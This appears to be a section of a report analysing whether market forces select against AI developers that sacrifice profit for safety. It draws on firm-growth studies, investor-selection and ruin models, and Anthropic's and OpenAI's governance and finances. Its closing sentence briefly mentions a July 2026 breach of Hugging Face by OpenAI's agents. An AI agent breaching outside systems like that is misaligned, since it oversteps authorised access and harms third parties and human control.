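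Productivity was closely linked to profit, with an average score of 0.35 in Italy and 0.42 in France on a 0-to-1 index of explanatory power. The link was strongest among the least productive firms, so falling far behind reduced a firm's profit more than moving further ahead raised it. Firms also kept about 94% of their relative profit margin from year to year in Italy and 97% in France. But profit was only weakly linked to growth. Bottazzi and colleagues estimate that in most industries it accounts for about 5% of the variance in growth rates.

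Selection may still be strong even if the figure for a single year is only 5%, because the effect of a lasting advantage adds up over time while luck tends to cancel out. If permanent differences in profit explained 5% of the variance in one year's growth, and the rest came from luck that was independent from year to year, they would explain about 21% of the variance in growth over five years and about half over twenty.

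Bottazzi and colleagues looked for such a build-up by averaging each firm's results over periods of four or five years, but found none. Their index was about 0.08 for profit, much the same as in the yearly data, and fell from about 0.12 to 0.04 for productivity. In a few industries, including Italian drinks and domestic appliances, firms grew more slowly in the periods when they were more profitable.

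However, this test was flawed because its equations gave each firm its own constant growth rate, which absorbs any benefit of being permanently better than the competition. Dosi and colleagues corrected for this in their four-country study by including each firm's average productivity. In the median industry, productivity then accounted for between 14% and 19% of the variance in sales growth, depending on the country. Almost all of this came from recent changes in productivity rather than from its level.

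Their median estimates show what this means in practice. If g is a firm's sales growth and q is now the logarithm of its productivity relative to its industry, then, leaving out the other terms,

g = 0.2 × q(this year) − 0.2 × q(last year).

A firm that becomes 10% more productive sells about 2% more that year. If it keeps the advantage, the two terms cancel in later years, and it grows no faster than its rivals. In Winter's channel, a lasting advantage adds to growth every year. Premise 3 of the argument about AI, that losses accumulate, depends on this compounding, which is largely absent from these manufacturing data.

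The estimates do not prove that productivity causes growth. A firm that wins a large order also looks more productive, because the same staff sell more. Dosi and colleagues conclude that such biases probably make productivity look more important than it is, so selection may be even weaker than their figures suggest.

Much of a firm's growth in any year remains unexplained. Within an average industry, yearly growth rates had a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points in France and 40 in the UK. Suppose two firms start at the same size and grow on average by 30% and 25% a year, with luck on this scale affecting each independently every year. After ten years, the slower firm would still be larger about 33% of the time with the French figure and 41% of the time with the British one. Alchian's caution about inferring skill from survival therefore seems justified.

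Bottazzi and colleagues suggest several reasons for the weak link. Firms in the same statistical category, such as Ferrari and Fiat, may hardly compete. Managers also differ in how much they want to invest and expand, and competition often leaves them free to choose. Some selection may also happen inside firms, when managers abandon old equipment or product lines.

Their study covers too short a period to rule out stronger selection over several decades. It also leaves out French firms that went through mergers or acquisitions, so it misses profitable ones that grew by buying a rival.

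### A weaker response in the United States

In the US, the link between businesses' productivity and their growth seems to have weakened. Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2020), in *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity*, found that employment had become less responsive to productivity. This explains a significant part of why jobs now move between American businesses more slowly than in earlier decades. The slowdown did not happen because businesses faced more similar shocks, since those shocks had become more varied.

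In a working-paper version, Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2018) found that the response of young high-technology firms after 2000 was about half of its 1990s peak in manufacturing and about two thirds of that peak across the whole economy. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a blog post on the working paper, objected that the later period includes the 2008–09 recession and the earlier one has nothing comparable. If productive firms could not borrow to hire during the recession, part of the decline may have been temporary.

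### How far the findings apply to AI

These studies suggest that some of the worst performers close, but that markets only weakly sort the remaining viable firms by profit. If AI worked like manufacturing, a cautious developer would have to keep up well enough to pay its bills, but a moderate sacrifice of profit would rarely drive it out of business. If a policy left it permanently 10% less productive than its rivals, its sales would fall once by about 2% and then grow at the same rate as theirs.

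The decomposition results also suggest that selection is weak. In the median industry, at least nine tenths of the productivity growth among continuing firms came from changes inside those firms. Caution differs from productivity, so this proportion may not carry over. If it did, caution would disappear from the frontier mainly because developers changed their policies, with selection playing a small part.

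Frontier AI differs from manufacturing in several ways, and its rapid growth is the clearest reason to expect faster selection. When an industry expands quickly, its firms' growth rates can differ much more. On the logarithmic scale that these studies use, the difference between tripling and doubling sales in a year is about 0.4, which is about two standard deviations of growth in French manufacturing, or one in British. The sorting calculation in the previous section shows how quickly such a difference changes market shares if it recurs. But if one developer triples its sales because of a single lucky product, the gap may not last and isn't evidence about either company's safety policy.

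Frequent new models could also speed up selection. In the manufacturing data, sales follow recent changes in productivity, and the closest equivalent in AI is probably the release of a better model. A developer that withholds a model gives up the sales it would have gained, but if the manufacturing pattern holds, it would recover them when it released the model, unless customers had become attached to a rival by then.

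The small number of frontier developers probably slows selection. Among new US firms, Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri found stronger selection in less concentrated industries, in low-technology ones and in services. They also found stronger selection among small and medium-sized manufacturers than among large ones. Frontier developers are large companies in a concentrated, high-technology industry, although they sell much of their AI as a service. But one closure matters far more in a small group. If two of six developers are cautious and one of them fails, the frontier loses half of its cautious developers, perhaps for reasons unrelated to caution.

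The AI industry's short record makes selection harder to detect but doesn't affect how fast it happens. If profit explained 5% of the variance in developers' growth, as it does in most of the Italian and French industries, a researcher would need about 155 independent yearly observations for an 80% chance of detecting the link at the usual 5% significance level. Collecting that many from six developers would take about 26 years. For now, a failure to find selection among AI developers would be weak evidence about whether it exists, and so would one cautious developer's decline.

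Some of the measures are also unsuitable for AI. Decker and colleagues study employment, but an AI developer can expand by buying computing power while hiring few people. Current profit can also mislead, because training costs come before any sales, so a developer that has just spent heavily on its next model may have profits as low as a failing manufacturer's.

Subsidy has the strongest effect in the other direction. A parent company or investor that covers a developer's losses can keep it open long after a manufacturer with the same finances would have closed. This slows the kind of selection Winter described, but it makes the developer dependent on its funders. If they judge it by how close its models are to the frontier, they could withdraw their support over a pause before the pause affected its profits.

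## Whether investors remove firms that forgo profit

A firm that earns too little to pay for its own growth can still raise money from outside investors. They can remove the firm by refusing to fund it, or by buying enough shares to replace its managers. Friedman thought capital markets strengthen selection for this reason. But when Blume and Easley added capital markets to their model of competing firms, they found his claim may fail.

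Whether investors remove firms that forgo profit depends on who the investors are. If they all forecast correctly and want the best return, and markets are complete (people can trade every future risk), nobody funds a firm that earns less than it could, so the firm never opens. But if some investors forecast badly, they may fund such a firm. As Blume and Easley point out, whether the firm survives then depends on whether the market weeds out those investors, because the firm lasts as long as they have money to give it.

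An established company can also keep raising money by selling its shares more cheaply. Suppose investors want a 10% annual return and expect a developer to be worth $1.1 trillion in a year, which makes it worth $1 trillion today. If a willingness to pause lowers that expected value to $990 billion, the company is worth $900 billion today. To raise $100 billion, it must sell about 11% of itself instead of 10%. The new investors still earn their 10%, and the earlier owners bear the cost of the policy. Investors would refuse altogether only if a cautious company would earn less than 10% on the new money.

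### Which investors keep their wealth

Mistaken investors do not always lose their money. *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1991) models "noise traders", who misjudge how much returns vary. An investor who underestimates risk buys more of the risky assets and can earn a higher return on average. In the model, such traders can come to hold most of the wealth with probability close to one, even though they take too much risk and consume more than others.

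The noise traders in this model don't affect prices, and Blume and Easley think this weakens the result. If mistaken investors owned most of the market, prices would reflect their mistakes, and better-informed investors could profit by trading against them.

In *The Market Organism*, Blume and Easley (2006) let investors' beliefs set prices. Their leading example has two possible events each year, and adapting it to AI accidents shows how wealth moves. Ann and Bob start with equal wealth. One security pays $1 if a serious accident happens that year, and another pays $1 if it doesn't. The first roughly represents a stake in a cautious developer, which gains customers after an accident, and the second roughly represents a stake in a faster rival. Ann thinks the chance of an accident is 20%, and Bob thinks it is 10%.

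In the model, Ann and Bob consume the same fraction of their wealth and invest the rest according to their beliefs, so Ann puts 20% of her investments into the accident security and Bob puts in 10% of his. The price of each security is the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth, so in the first year the accident security costs 15 cents and the other costs 85.

Ann has 47% of their combined wealth after a quiet year and 67% after an accident. Each accident doubles her wealth relative to Bob's and each quiet year cuts it by a ninth, so it takes about six quiet years to reverse her gain from one accident. Ann eventually owns nearly everything if accidents happen in more than about 14.5% of years, and Bob does if they are rarer.

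The general rule measures how far an investor's beliefs are from the truth. If p is the true probability of an event and b is the probability she gives it, her error is

I = Σ p × ln(p/b),

where the sum runs over all the events. The error is zero if she is right. Her survival index is

ln β − I,

where β is again her discount factor. Anyone whose index is lower than somebody else's eventually loses her share of the wealth.

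A more patient investor can therefore outlast a more accurate one. If the true chance of an accident is 10%, Bob's error is zero and Ann's is about 0.037. If Bob's discount factor is 0.92, Ann outlasts him if her discount factor is above about 0.954. The price of the accident security would then settle at her mistaken 20 cents.

Alvaro Sandroni found in 2000 that, in complete markets with equally patient investors, only those who forecast correctly survive, if there are any. Blume and Easley (2006) showed in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* that this result does not depend on the details of his model. Investors' attitudes to risk do not affect who survives, provided that the economy's output stays within limits. Blume and Easley warn that their conclusions may fail if output grows too quickly, which matters to anyone who expects AI to speed up economic growth.

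### When people cannot trade every risk

Investors with accurate beliefs can be driven out of incomplete markets. In an example from Blume and Easley, some investors are too optimistic about an asset and bid up its price. Accurate investors see that it now offers a poor return, so they save less and spend more. This is their best choice, but it shrinks their share of the wealth until the optimists own almost everything. In complete markets, the accurate investors could have bet directly against the optimists.

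Excessive optimism about AI could therefore keep a cautious developer in business. Its backers might overestimate the whole industry's profits and keep funding a company that earns less than its rivals, while sceptics don't invest.

Markets are also bound to be incomplete for the worst outcomes. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi compares Anthropic's shares with its bonds and remarks that the two would perform identically if the company's AI killed everyone. No security can reward an investor for having foreseen that. An investor who pays for caution because she correctly fears extinction loses money in every future in which people survive, so selection among investors works against her.

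### How long the selection takes

Even in complete markets, mistaken investors lose their wealth slowly. In the accident example, suppose the true chance is 10%, Bob knows this, and Ann is as patient as he is. Replacing the difference in growth with Ann's error in the formula from Winter's channel gives the typical time for her share to fall from half to a tenth.

| Chance that Ann gives an accident | Years until she has a tenth of the wealth |
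|---|---|
| 12% | about 1,100 |
| 15% | about 200 |
| 20% | about 60 |
| 30% | about 19 |

Hongjun Yan, in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008), found that market selection can take hundreds of years, even when investors make substantial errors. He also found that investors' attitudes to risk affect their survival in a growing economy.

Luck hides the effect in the meantime. If Ann thinks the chance is 20% and it is really 10%, she is still richer than Bob after ten years about 26% of the time, because two accidents in a decade are enough to put her ahead. If the chance really is 20%, Bob is still richer about 38% of the time. A few years of good or bad returns from a cautious developer would therefore be weak evidence of whether its backers were right.

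### Two reasons to back a cautious developer

Ann backs the cautious developer because she expects to make money. She may think customers will pay for safety, or that a careless rival will eventually have a ruinous accident. If she is right, she gets richer and can fund the company again. Otherwise her wealth shrinks, though perhaps too slowly to affect a company that needs money this decade.

Other backers may knowingly accept a lower return because they want the company to be careful. Their forecasts can be perfectly accurate, so whether their wealth lasts depends on how much of it they spend. Suppose that most investors earn 10% a year and spend 4% of their wealth. If a backer has put everything into a developer that returns 7%, her wealth will grow as fast as theirs only if she spends no more than about 1.3% of it.

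Her position is much easier if the developer is only a small part of her wealth. If 5% of her wealth is in the developer and the rest earns 10%, she can spend 3.9% a year and keep pace with everyone else. Someone with other sources of income can therefore subsidise caution almost indefinitely. This is harder at the frontier because the companies are so large. Backers would need $6 trillion between them to own a fifth of a $1.5 trillion company while keeping that stake to 5% of their wealth. They could own less if ordinary investors held the remaining shares at a lower price. New sympathetic backers may also appear, which the models leave out because they follow a fixed group of investors.

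Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 suggests that a reputation for caution does not deter investors. According to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), the company had planned to sell shares at $70 to $78 but sold them at $83, and the price ended the first day at $97.17. The buyers may have expected caution to be profitable, accepted that it might cost them money, or assumed that Anthropic would rarely use its freedom to give up profit. thezvi reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will not slow down development unless the rest of the industry does, and thinks that the company plays down its willingness to bear real costs for safety. If investors read it the same way, we can infer little from the share price about how they would treat a developer that paused alone.

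### Takeover and how companies block it

Patient backers do not protect a company from takeover if anyone can buy its shares. Henry Manne described the threat in 1965. If managers give up profit, the share price falls, and a bidder can buy the company, replace them and keep the gain. Suppose a developer is worth $900 billion with its cautious policy and $1 trillion without it. A bidder who pays $950 billion and drops the policy makes $50 billion. The company survives, so in this report's terms the takeover is forced adaptation, not selection.

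Takeovers are harder than this calculation implies. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart pointed out in 1980 that a small shareholder who expects the bid to succeed does better by keeping her shares until they are worth the full amount. If everyone does this, the bidder has to pay $1 trillion and gains nothing. Few buyers could finance a bid that large anyway.

Many companies also make themselves hard to buy. Some have dual-class shares, which let the founders keep most of the votes while the public owns most of the stock. In 2025, 41% of companies that listed in the US had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter cited in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Other companies stagger their board elections, so a bidder needs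 years to replace most of the directors.

Investors do not seem to punish companies for using dual-class shares to keep founders in control. Lichtenberg reports Ritter's comparison of technology companies that have listed since 1980 with similar stocks. In the three years after listing, companies with dual-class shares did about 19 percentage points better than similar stocks, while companies with a single class did 2.4 points worse. But founders can probably insist on keeping control when investors are eager to buy, so better companies may be more likely to have dual-class shares.

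### Companies that foundations own

Industrial foundations control several large Danish companies, including the drug maker Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg. An industrial foundation is a non-profit body that holds a controlling stake in a business, usually donated by the founder. The foundation has no owners, so nobody can buy it. If takeovers are an important part of selection, companies with this protection should last longer than others.

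In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), Steen Thomsen, Thomas Poulsen and colleagues found that foundation-owned Danish companies changed owners and managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than other Danish firms.

Foundation ownership may not be why these companies last longer, because founders rarely set up a foundation to look after a failing business. Suppose that half of all firms are strong, with a 50% chance of lasting forty years, and half are weak, with a 10% chance, so the average is 30%. If founders donate only strong firms, half of the foundation-owned companies will last forty years and fewer than 30% of the others will, even if foundation ownership has no effect on survival. A fairer test would compare foundation-owned companies with other firms that had the same age, profit and debt at the time of the donation.

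Foundation-owned companies do not necessarily give up profit. Thomsen and Caspar Rose found in 2004 that listed Danish companies with foundation owners performed at least as well as others. The evidence suggests that a company can last for decades without owners who could sell it or who want its profits for themselves. It is weaker evidence about whether a company can last if it repeatedly earns less than it could.

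Unlike the Danish companies, OpenAI and Anthropic set up their unusual controls before anyone knew how successful they would be. OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015, and Anthropic created its trust in 2023. But people study these two because they succeeded, and less successful companies with similar arrangements may have disappeared without much notice.

### Who controls the AI developers

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its listing, that purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". This duty gives directors a legal defense if they pause development at the expense of profit, but it does not require them to pause.

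Anthropic's voting rules protect it from a takeover. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the directors, four of the seven according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The seven founders jointly hold a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. A bidder who bought every share on the stock market would have 49.9% of those votes and could not replace the board.

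Lichtenberg explains that if most of the founders cannot agree on how to use the special share, its votes match those of the public shareholders. The share disappears once the group that holds it has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board would then move to staggered elections, with directors serving three-year terms.

These arrangements protect Anthropic from outsiders, but they do less to stop insiders from overriding its caution. The founders and shareholders can dissolve the trust with the approval of all seven founders and a majority of votes. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could unite against the trustees in a dispute over whether to delay a model. The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, but the directors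 it elects have a majority on the board. thezvi thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees include a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and the head of a national security think tank.

Investors can still put pressure on Anthropic through the share price, because its founders and employees own so much of the stock. According to NPR, each founder's stake is worth more than $20 billion, and employees together hold an estimated $232 billion. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, so a founder with a $20 billion stake would keep $4 billion. If a pause cut the share price by a tenth, that founder would lose $400 million, and the causes receiving the rest would lose $1.6 billion.

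OpenAI is also a public benefit corporation. Under a restructuring completed in October 2025, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors, although it then owned only about a quarter of the shares. Nobody can therefore take over OpenAI without the Foundation's consent. A safety committee of the Foundation can also order the company to hold back a model.

Such rights can be difficult to use. OpenAI's non-profit board had full legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so in November 2023. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, a major investor in the company, and Altman returned within days. A board that ordered a costly pause might face the same threat, although Altman's dismissal was not over a pause.

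Founder control protects a company's policy from investors, whether or not the policy is cautious. Mark Zuckerberg owns well under a fifth of Meta but holds most of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. He could pause AI development for a year and shareholders could not remove him. He could also ignore shareholders who wanted more caution. Meta resisted shareholder activists over children's safety for years, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, and agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve the concerns.

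### How much the developers need new money

Investors who cannot outvote a company's managers may still be able to refuse them money. Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*. In November it sold 956 million shares at $83 each, for about $79 billion, and planned to sell another $26 billion privately. These sums total roughly $237 billion, before fees and any change since June.

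Anthropic has also signed cloud computing agreements worth around $450 billion over the next seven to ten years, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes, and it cannot cancel most of them. A wider count by The New York Times, in The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, comes to $807 billion over a decade, some of it conditional. Spread evenly, the $450 billion would be $45 billion to $64 billion a year. With no revenue and no other costs, Anthropic's money would cover its commitments for roughly four to five years, or about three years on the wider count.

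A pause of a few months would therefore not leave Anthropic dependent on investors. The company would also keep selling its existing models while training was paused, and in the second quarter of 2026 those sales brought in its first operating profit, close to $1 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs*.

A pause long enough to stop Anthropic's growth would be more dangerous. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year at that rate, while its commitments, by the wider count, average $81 billion a year. Anthropic would have to draw on its savings and eventually return to investors for more money. Pausing would save little on computing, since Anthropic owes much of the money "regardless of actual usage".

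Anthropic's suppliers may have more influence over it than its shareholders do. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell it computing power, resell its models and compete with it. Amazon and Google have also invested in the company. Their shares carry no votes, so they cannot outvote the founders, but Anthropic needs their data centres.

OpenAI probably depends more on new investment than Anthropic does. Its losses grew in the quarter when Anthropic first made an operating profit, according to Mint, and it has postponed its listing until 2027. The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records* (2026) suggests that investors who already feel they own too much AI stock might decline to buy the next company to list. Although the Foundation can order OpenAI to pause, investors could refuse to cover the company's losses during the pause.

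Unlike the other two, Meta can pay for AI out of advertising profits. Even so, it was seeking up to $95 billion in its largest ever share sale, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. Zuckerberg can raise money this way without giving up control as long as his shares still carry most of the votes. Investors who disliked his AI policy could only decline to buy, and Meta would then have to borrow more or build less.

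## Why the firm with the highest expected profit may not survive

Expected profit is an average over good and bad luck, so the firm with the highest expected profit can still run out of money, even though reinvested profits and outside investment both seem to favour it. In *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, Dutta and Radner (1999) built a model in which a profit-maximising firm is certain to go bankrupt eventually, while some firms that give up profit have a chance of lasting for ever.

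### How paying out profits leads to ruin

In the model, a firm's capital is what it started with, plus its earnings so far, minus what its owners have withdrawn:

Y(t) = y + X(t) − W(t).

Earnings vary around an average and can be negative. Ruin is the point at which Y reaches zero and the firm must close.

Dutta and Radner measure profit by the owners' withdrawals. If they measured it by earnings instead, the best policy would be to withdraw nothing, since every withdrawal brings ruin closer without adding to earnings. The owners would then never receive any money, which Dutta and Radner consider unacceptable.

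A dollar left in the firm helps to cover future losses, but each extra dollar helps less than the one before. The owners withdraw any dollar that would be worth more in their own hands. If they are maximising profit, they therefore withdraw nothing while the firm's capital is below some level b, and withdraw everything above b. The firm's capital never exceeds b, and from b there is always some chance that a run of losses will use it all up. The firm faces this risk again each time its capital returns to b, so such a run eventually ruins it.

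Suppose a firm starts with $4 billion and earns an average of $1 billion a year, with a standard deviation of $2 billion. If its owners discount the future at 5% a year, Dutta and Radner's equations give a b of about $8.4 billion and an average life of about 110 years. At a discount rate of 10%, b falls to about $5.7 billion and the average life falls to 26 years.

### Firms that can last for ever

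A firm that withdraws less than it earns can escape ruin. If m is its average earnings minus its withdrawals, v is the variance of its earnings and y is its starting capital, its chance of ever being ruined is

exp(−2my/v).

The formula requires m to be positive. If the firm withdraws as much as it earns on average, or more, ruin is certain.

With no withdrawals, the firm in the example has m = 1, v = 4 and y = 4, so its chance of ruin is exp(−2), or about 13.5%. If it pays out half of its average earnings, m falls to 0.5 and the chance of ruin rises to about 37%. Starting with $8 billion instead of $4 billion would bring that chance back to 13.5%. Most of the danger comes early, because a firm that survives its first years has usually built up enough capital that only an extraordinary run of losses could ruin it.

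This safety costs the owners money. At a 5% discount rate, the payments they can expect from the profit-maximising policy are worth $14.9 billion today, compared with $7.3 billion if the firm pays out half of average earnings and $9.4 billion if it pays out 90%. At 90%, though, the firm has only an 18% chance of lasting for ever.

### Why investors might fund them

Dutta and Radner argue that a firm has to offer investors only the market return, which may be well below the best return it could manage. This is their answer to the objection that investors who could get $14.9 billion might refuse to fund a policy worth $7.3 billion.

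Suppose the firm in the example needs $5 billion, including $1 billion in unrecoverable start-up costs. At best, each dollar invested would bring payments worth about $3. If investors can get only $1.20 per dollar elsewhere, the firm has to promise them $6 billion, and even the policy of paying out half covers that.

This slack exists if firms differ enough in how productive they could be. The market return then depends on the last firm to get funding, which has to maximise profit to attract any money, while more productive firms can fall somewhat short of maximum profit and still be funded. There is no slack if equally productive profit maximisers can absorb all of investors' money, or if everyone can copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit. Dutta and Radner accept that the selection argument holds in the second case, but any delay in copying is enough to restore their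 result.

In the paper's example, the founder funds the firm's survival by leaving her share of the profits in it as a reserve. Investors still get the market return, so they lose nothing by backing her instead of a profit maximiser that offers the same return. This is like the backer who subsidises a cautious developer, except that the subsidy comes from the person running the company.

Dutta and Radner also let new firms enter at regular intervals. Profit maximisers keep arriving and failing, so their number levels off. The number of firms that never fail keeps growing, so eventually nearly all the firms in business are ones that did not maximise profit.

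Firms that never fail can take a very long time to outnumber profit maximisers. Suppose that ten new profit maximisers enter each year and last 110 years on average, along with one firm that pays out half of its earnings and so has a 63% chance of lasting for ever. The number of profit maximisers levels off at about 1,100, and the firms that never fail need about 1,700 years to reach that number. The result also holds only if the industry has room for an unlimited number of firms, and the AI frontier has room for only a few.

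Dutta and Radner's result is also about the number of firms that survive, not how much capital they hold. They mention an earlier model by Dutta and Sundaram in which firms that aim to survive become the majority, but the few remaining profit maximisers hold most of the wealth. If that happened in AI, most developers might be prudent, but the richest would be profit maximisers, and they would still build the most capable models.

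### Whether managers prefer survival to profit

This matters only if some firms actually give up profit to survive. *Survival versus Profit Maximization in a Dynamic Stochastic Experiment* (Oprea, 2014) tested this in a laboratory version of the same problem. Each participant had a cash account that rose or fell at random several times a second, and set the level above which the computer would pay out the excess. An account that ran out stayed at zero until the end of the round. Rounds ended at random, and any cash left in the account disappeared, so participants earned only what the computer had paid out.

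Participants moved towards the most profitable cash level when it also gave the account a good chance of surviving, but they persistently kept too much cash in the account when profit and survival conflicted. Changes to the feedback, the odds and the wording of the task did not eliminate this tendency.

Ordinary risk aversion cannot explain the hoarding. Oprea points out in the paper's supplement that money left in the account is at risk, so someone who only wanted safe earnings would withdraw it sooner. An extremely risk-averse participant would empty the account at once and accept bankruptcy. The participants seem to have valued survival for its own sake, or confused it with earnings.

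The participants were playing for small sums, not managing companies, but the experiment makes it plausible that firms differ in how much they value survival, and selection can occur only if they do. The experiment is weaker evidence about safety policies, because a manager who badly wants the company to survive might refuse to pause for that reason.

### Objections to the certainty of ruin

Dutta and Radner assume that returns fall as a firm grows. They note that the maximum profit would otherwise be either infinite or zero. A developer that still earns a high return on each new data centre has not reached the level b at which it should start paying out, so a profit maximiser and a firm trying to survive might both reinvest everything for now. Their reserves could still differ, because money spent on a data centre can't cover a loss.

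The assumption that owners never put in more money is more doubtful. If a profitable firm runs out of cash through bad luck, its owners have good reason to rescue it. *An optimization dichotomy for capital injections and absolutely continuous dividend strategies* (Renaud, Roch and Simard, 2023) found that the owners' best policy is either to add money every time the cash runs out, so that the firm is never ruined, or never to add any. *Optimization of capital injections and absolutely continuous dividend payments* (Guérin, Mata and colleagues, 2026) extended this result to firms whose average earnings and risks change with their capital.

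Owners should rescue a firm that has run out of cash if an extra dollar is worth more to the firm than it costs to raise. At a 5% discount rate, that dollar is worth about $8 to the firm in the example. Raising a dollar would have to cost more than $8 before its owners should let it fail, so under any normal financing terms this profit maximiser would never be ruined.

Dutta and Radner expected this objection and replied that each rescue may cost more than the last, until the owners prefer to give up. However, *Optimal Dividends and Proactive Capital Injection over a Finite Horizon* (2026) points out that owners who expect raising money to become more expensive may add it before the reserve runs out.

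Their reply is more convincing for large, sudden losses than for ordinary bad years. In *Optimal dividend and capital injection under self-exciting claims* (2025), which models an insurer, the owners cover a shortfall up to a threshold and let the firm go bankrupt if the shortfall is larger. *Optimal dividend policies with random profitability* (2017) finds that a rescue also depends on the firm's current profitability. A serious AI accident could leave a developer with enormous liabilities and drive away its customers, and investors would then have little reason to save it.

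### Expected value and long-run growth

The firm in Dutta and Radner's model fails because its owners withdraw too much money. A firm can also fail by risking too much of its capital at once, even if its owners withdraw nothing.

*A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956) describes a gambler who gets tips over an unreliable wire. If the tips are right 60% of the time and the bets pay even money, he maximizes his expected capital by staking everything on every bet. After ten bets, his expected capital is 6.2 times what he started with, but he has a 99.4% chance of being broke and a 0.6% chance of having 1,024 times his starting money.

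Kelly proposed maximising the long-run growth rate instead. If the gambler stakes a fraction f of his capital each time, wins with probability q and loses with probability p, this rate is

G = q × ln(1 + f) + p × ln(1 − f).

The long-run growth rate of the gambler's capital is highest when f = q − p, which here means staking 20%. His capital then grows by about 2% per bet, and he eventually gets ahead of anyone who always stakes a different fraction, and stays ahead.

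The same applies to firms that reinvest their profits. Suppose that each year a bold firm has a 90% chance of multiplying its capital by 1.5 and a 10% chance of multiplying it by 0.02. Its expected growth factor is

0.9 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 1.352.

A steady firm multiplies its capital by 1.2 every year, so its expected growth is lower. But growth compounds, and in a typical decade the bold firm has nine good years and one bad one:

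1.5⁹ × 0.02 ≈ 0.77.

The firm with the higher expected profit ends the decade with less capital than it started with, and over the long run it shrinks by about 2.6% a year. The steady firm has about 6.2 times its original capital after ten years.

The average capital of many firms can grow while a typical firm shrinks, because a few lucky firms hold most of the money. *Ergodicity breaking in geometric Brownian motion* (2012) describes the same effect when capital fluctuates continuously. If the expected growth rate is μ and the volatility is σ, a single firm's long-run growth rate is μ − σ²/2. With expected growth of 20% and volatility of 70%, the average over many firms grows, but each firm shrinks by 4.5% a year in the long run.

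It can still be rational to want the highest expected value. Kelly gave the example of a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but forbids him to reinvest his winnings. His gains do not compound, so he should take the bet with the highest expected value. *Group Selection as Behavioral Adaptation to Systematic Risk* adds that maximising long-run growth is optimal only for investors with logarithmic utility, who value each doubling of their wealth equally. But a firm's survival in the market depends on how much capital it has left, whatever its owners want.

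Investors may therefore want a developer to take more risk than is good for its survival. An investor who splits her money equally among a hundred bold firms and rebalances every year can expect to earn close to 35% a year, provided the firms have their bad years at different times. If their bad years coincide, her portfolio shrinks in the long run, just as each firm does.

### When a pause makes a developer safer

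Prudent firms in these models keep more capital because they pay their owners less. Caution about AI is different because a firm that pauses development earns less.

The ruin formula depends on average earnings and variance only through their ratio, m/v. Suppose the firm in the example withdraws nothing and adopts a safety policy that costs a tenth of its average earnings. Then m falls to 0.9, and the firm's chance of ruin rises from 13.5% to 16.5%. The policy makes the firm safer only if it also reduces the variance by more than a tenth. Pausing could do this by preventing lawsuits and failed launches, but it could also make earnings less steady if releases became less predictable.

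Dutta and Radner found that even a profit maximiser becomes careful when it is nearly out of capital, choosing the activities with the best ratio of average earnings to variance. As its capital grows, it accepts more variance for higher earnings, and when its capital reaches a level b, it chooses the highest average earnings regardless of variance. A rich developer would therefore have less commercial reason to be careful than a struggling one. This applies only to losses that reserves can absorb, and the worst AI accidents might be too large for any company's reserves.

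### Who bears the loss

Whether the market rewards a cautious developer for avoiding accidents depends on who would have borne the loss. Suppose a careless developer multiplies its capital by 1.30 in a normal year, a cautious one multiplies its capital by 1.25, and only the careless one causes accidents.

If an accident halves the careless developer's capital but doesn't affect the cautious developer's, the cautious developer grows faster in the long run when accidents happen more often than about once every 18 years, or in more than about 5.7% of years. If an accident would ruin the careless developer, any fixed yearly chance of one is enough for the cautious developer to outlast it eventually, as long as the cautious developer stays in business. Lost customers, damages and being barred from a market are losses that can fall on the careless developer alone.

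An accident that halves both developers' capital does not change their relative size, so the careless developer still gains 4% on its rival every year, however often accidents happen. One company's accident could hurt both if a government responded by stopping all frontier training, or if the public lost trust in AI generally. The cautious developer would then pay for its own safety measures and also share the cost of its rival's mistake.

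A cautious developer also shares the benefit of its caution with its rivals. Suppose six developers each have an independent 2% chance per year of causing an industry-wide loss. If one of them eliminates its own risk, the yearly chance of at least one such loss falls from 11.4% to 9.6%. The other five benefit from this reduction without paying for it. Models of AI races often assume shared losses of this kind.

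A large financial reserve might let a developer survive an industry-wide loss that ruined its rivals. But a costly safety policy leaves less money to build that reserve, so caution about safety can conflict with financial caution.

If a catastrophe left no market, a cautious developer could not profit from its caution, just as an investor who had foreseen the catastrophe could not profit from that foresight. Until the catastrophe happened, competition would favour the policy that caused it, even if it were certain to happen eventually.

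Some losses fall on people outside the industry. A developer can lose no more than it has, so if a company worth $1 trillion causes $5 trillion of damage, others bear at least $4 trillion of it. A single accident can also cause several kinds of loss at once, as the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents might have done if it had been worse.

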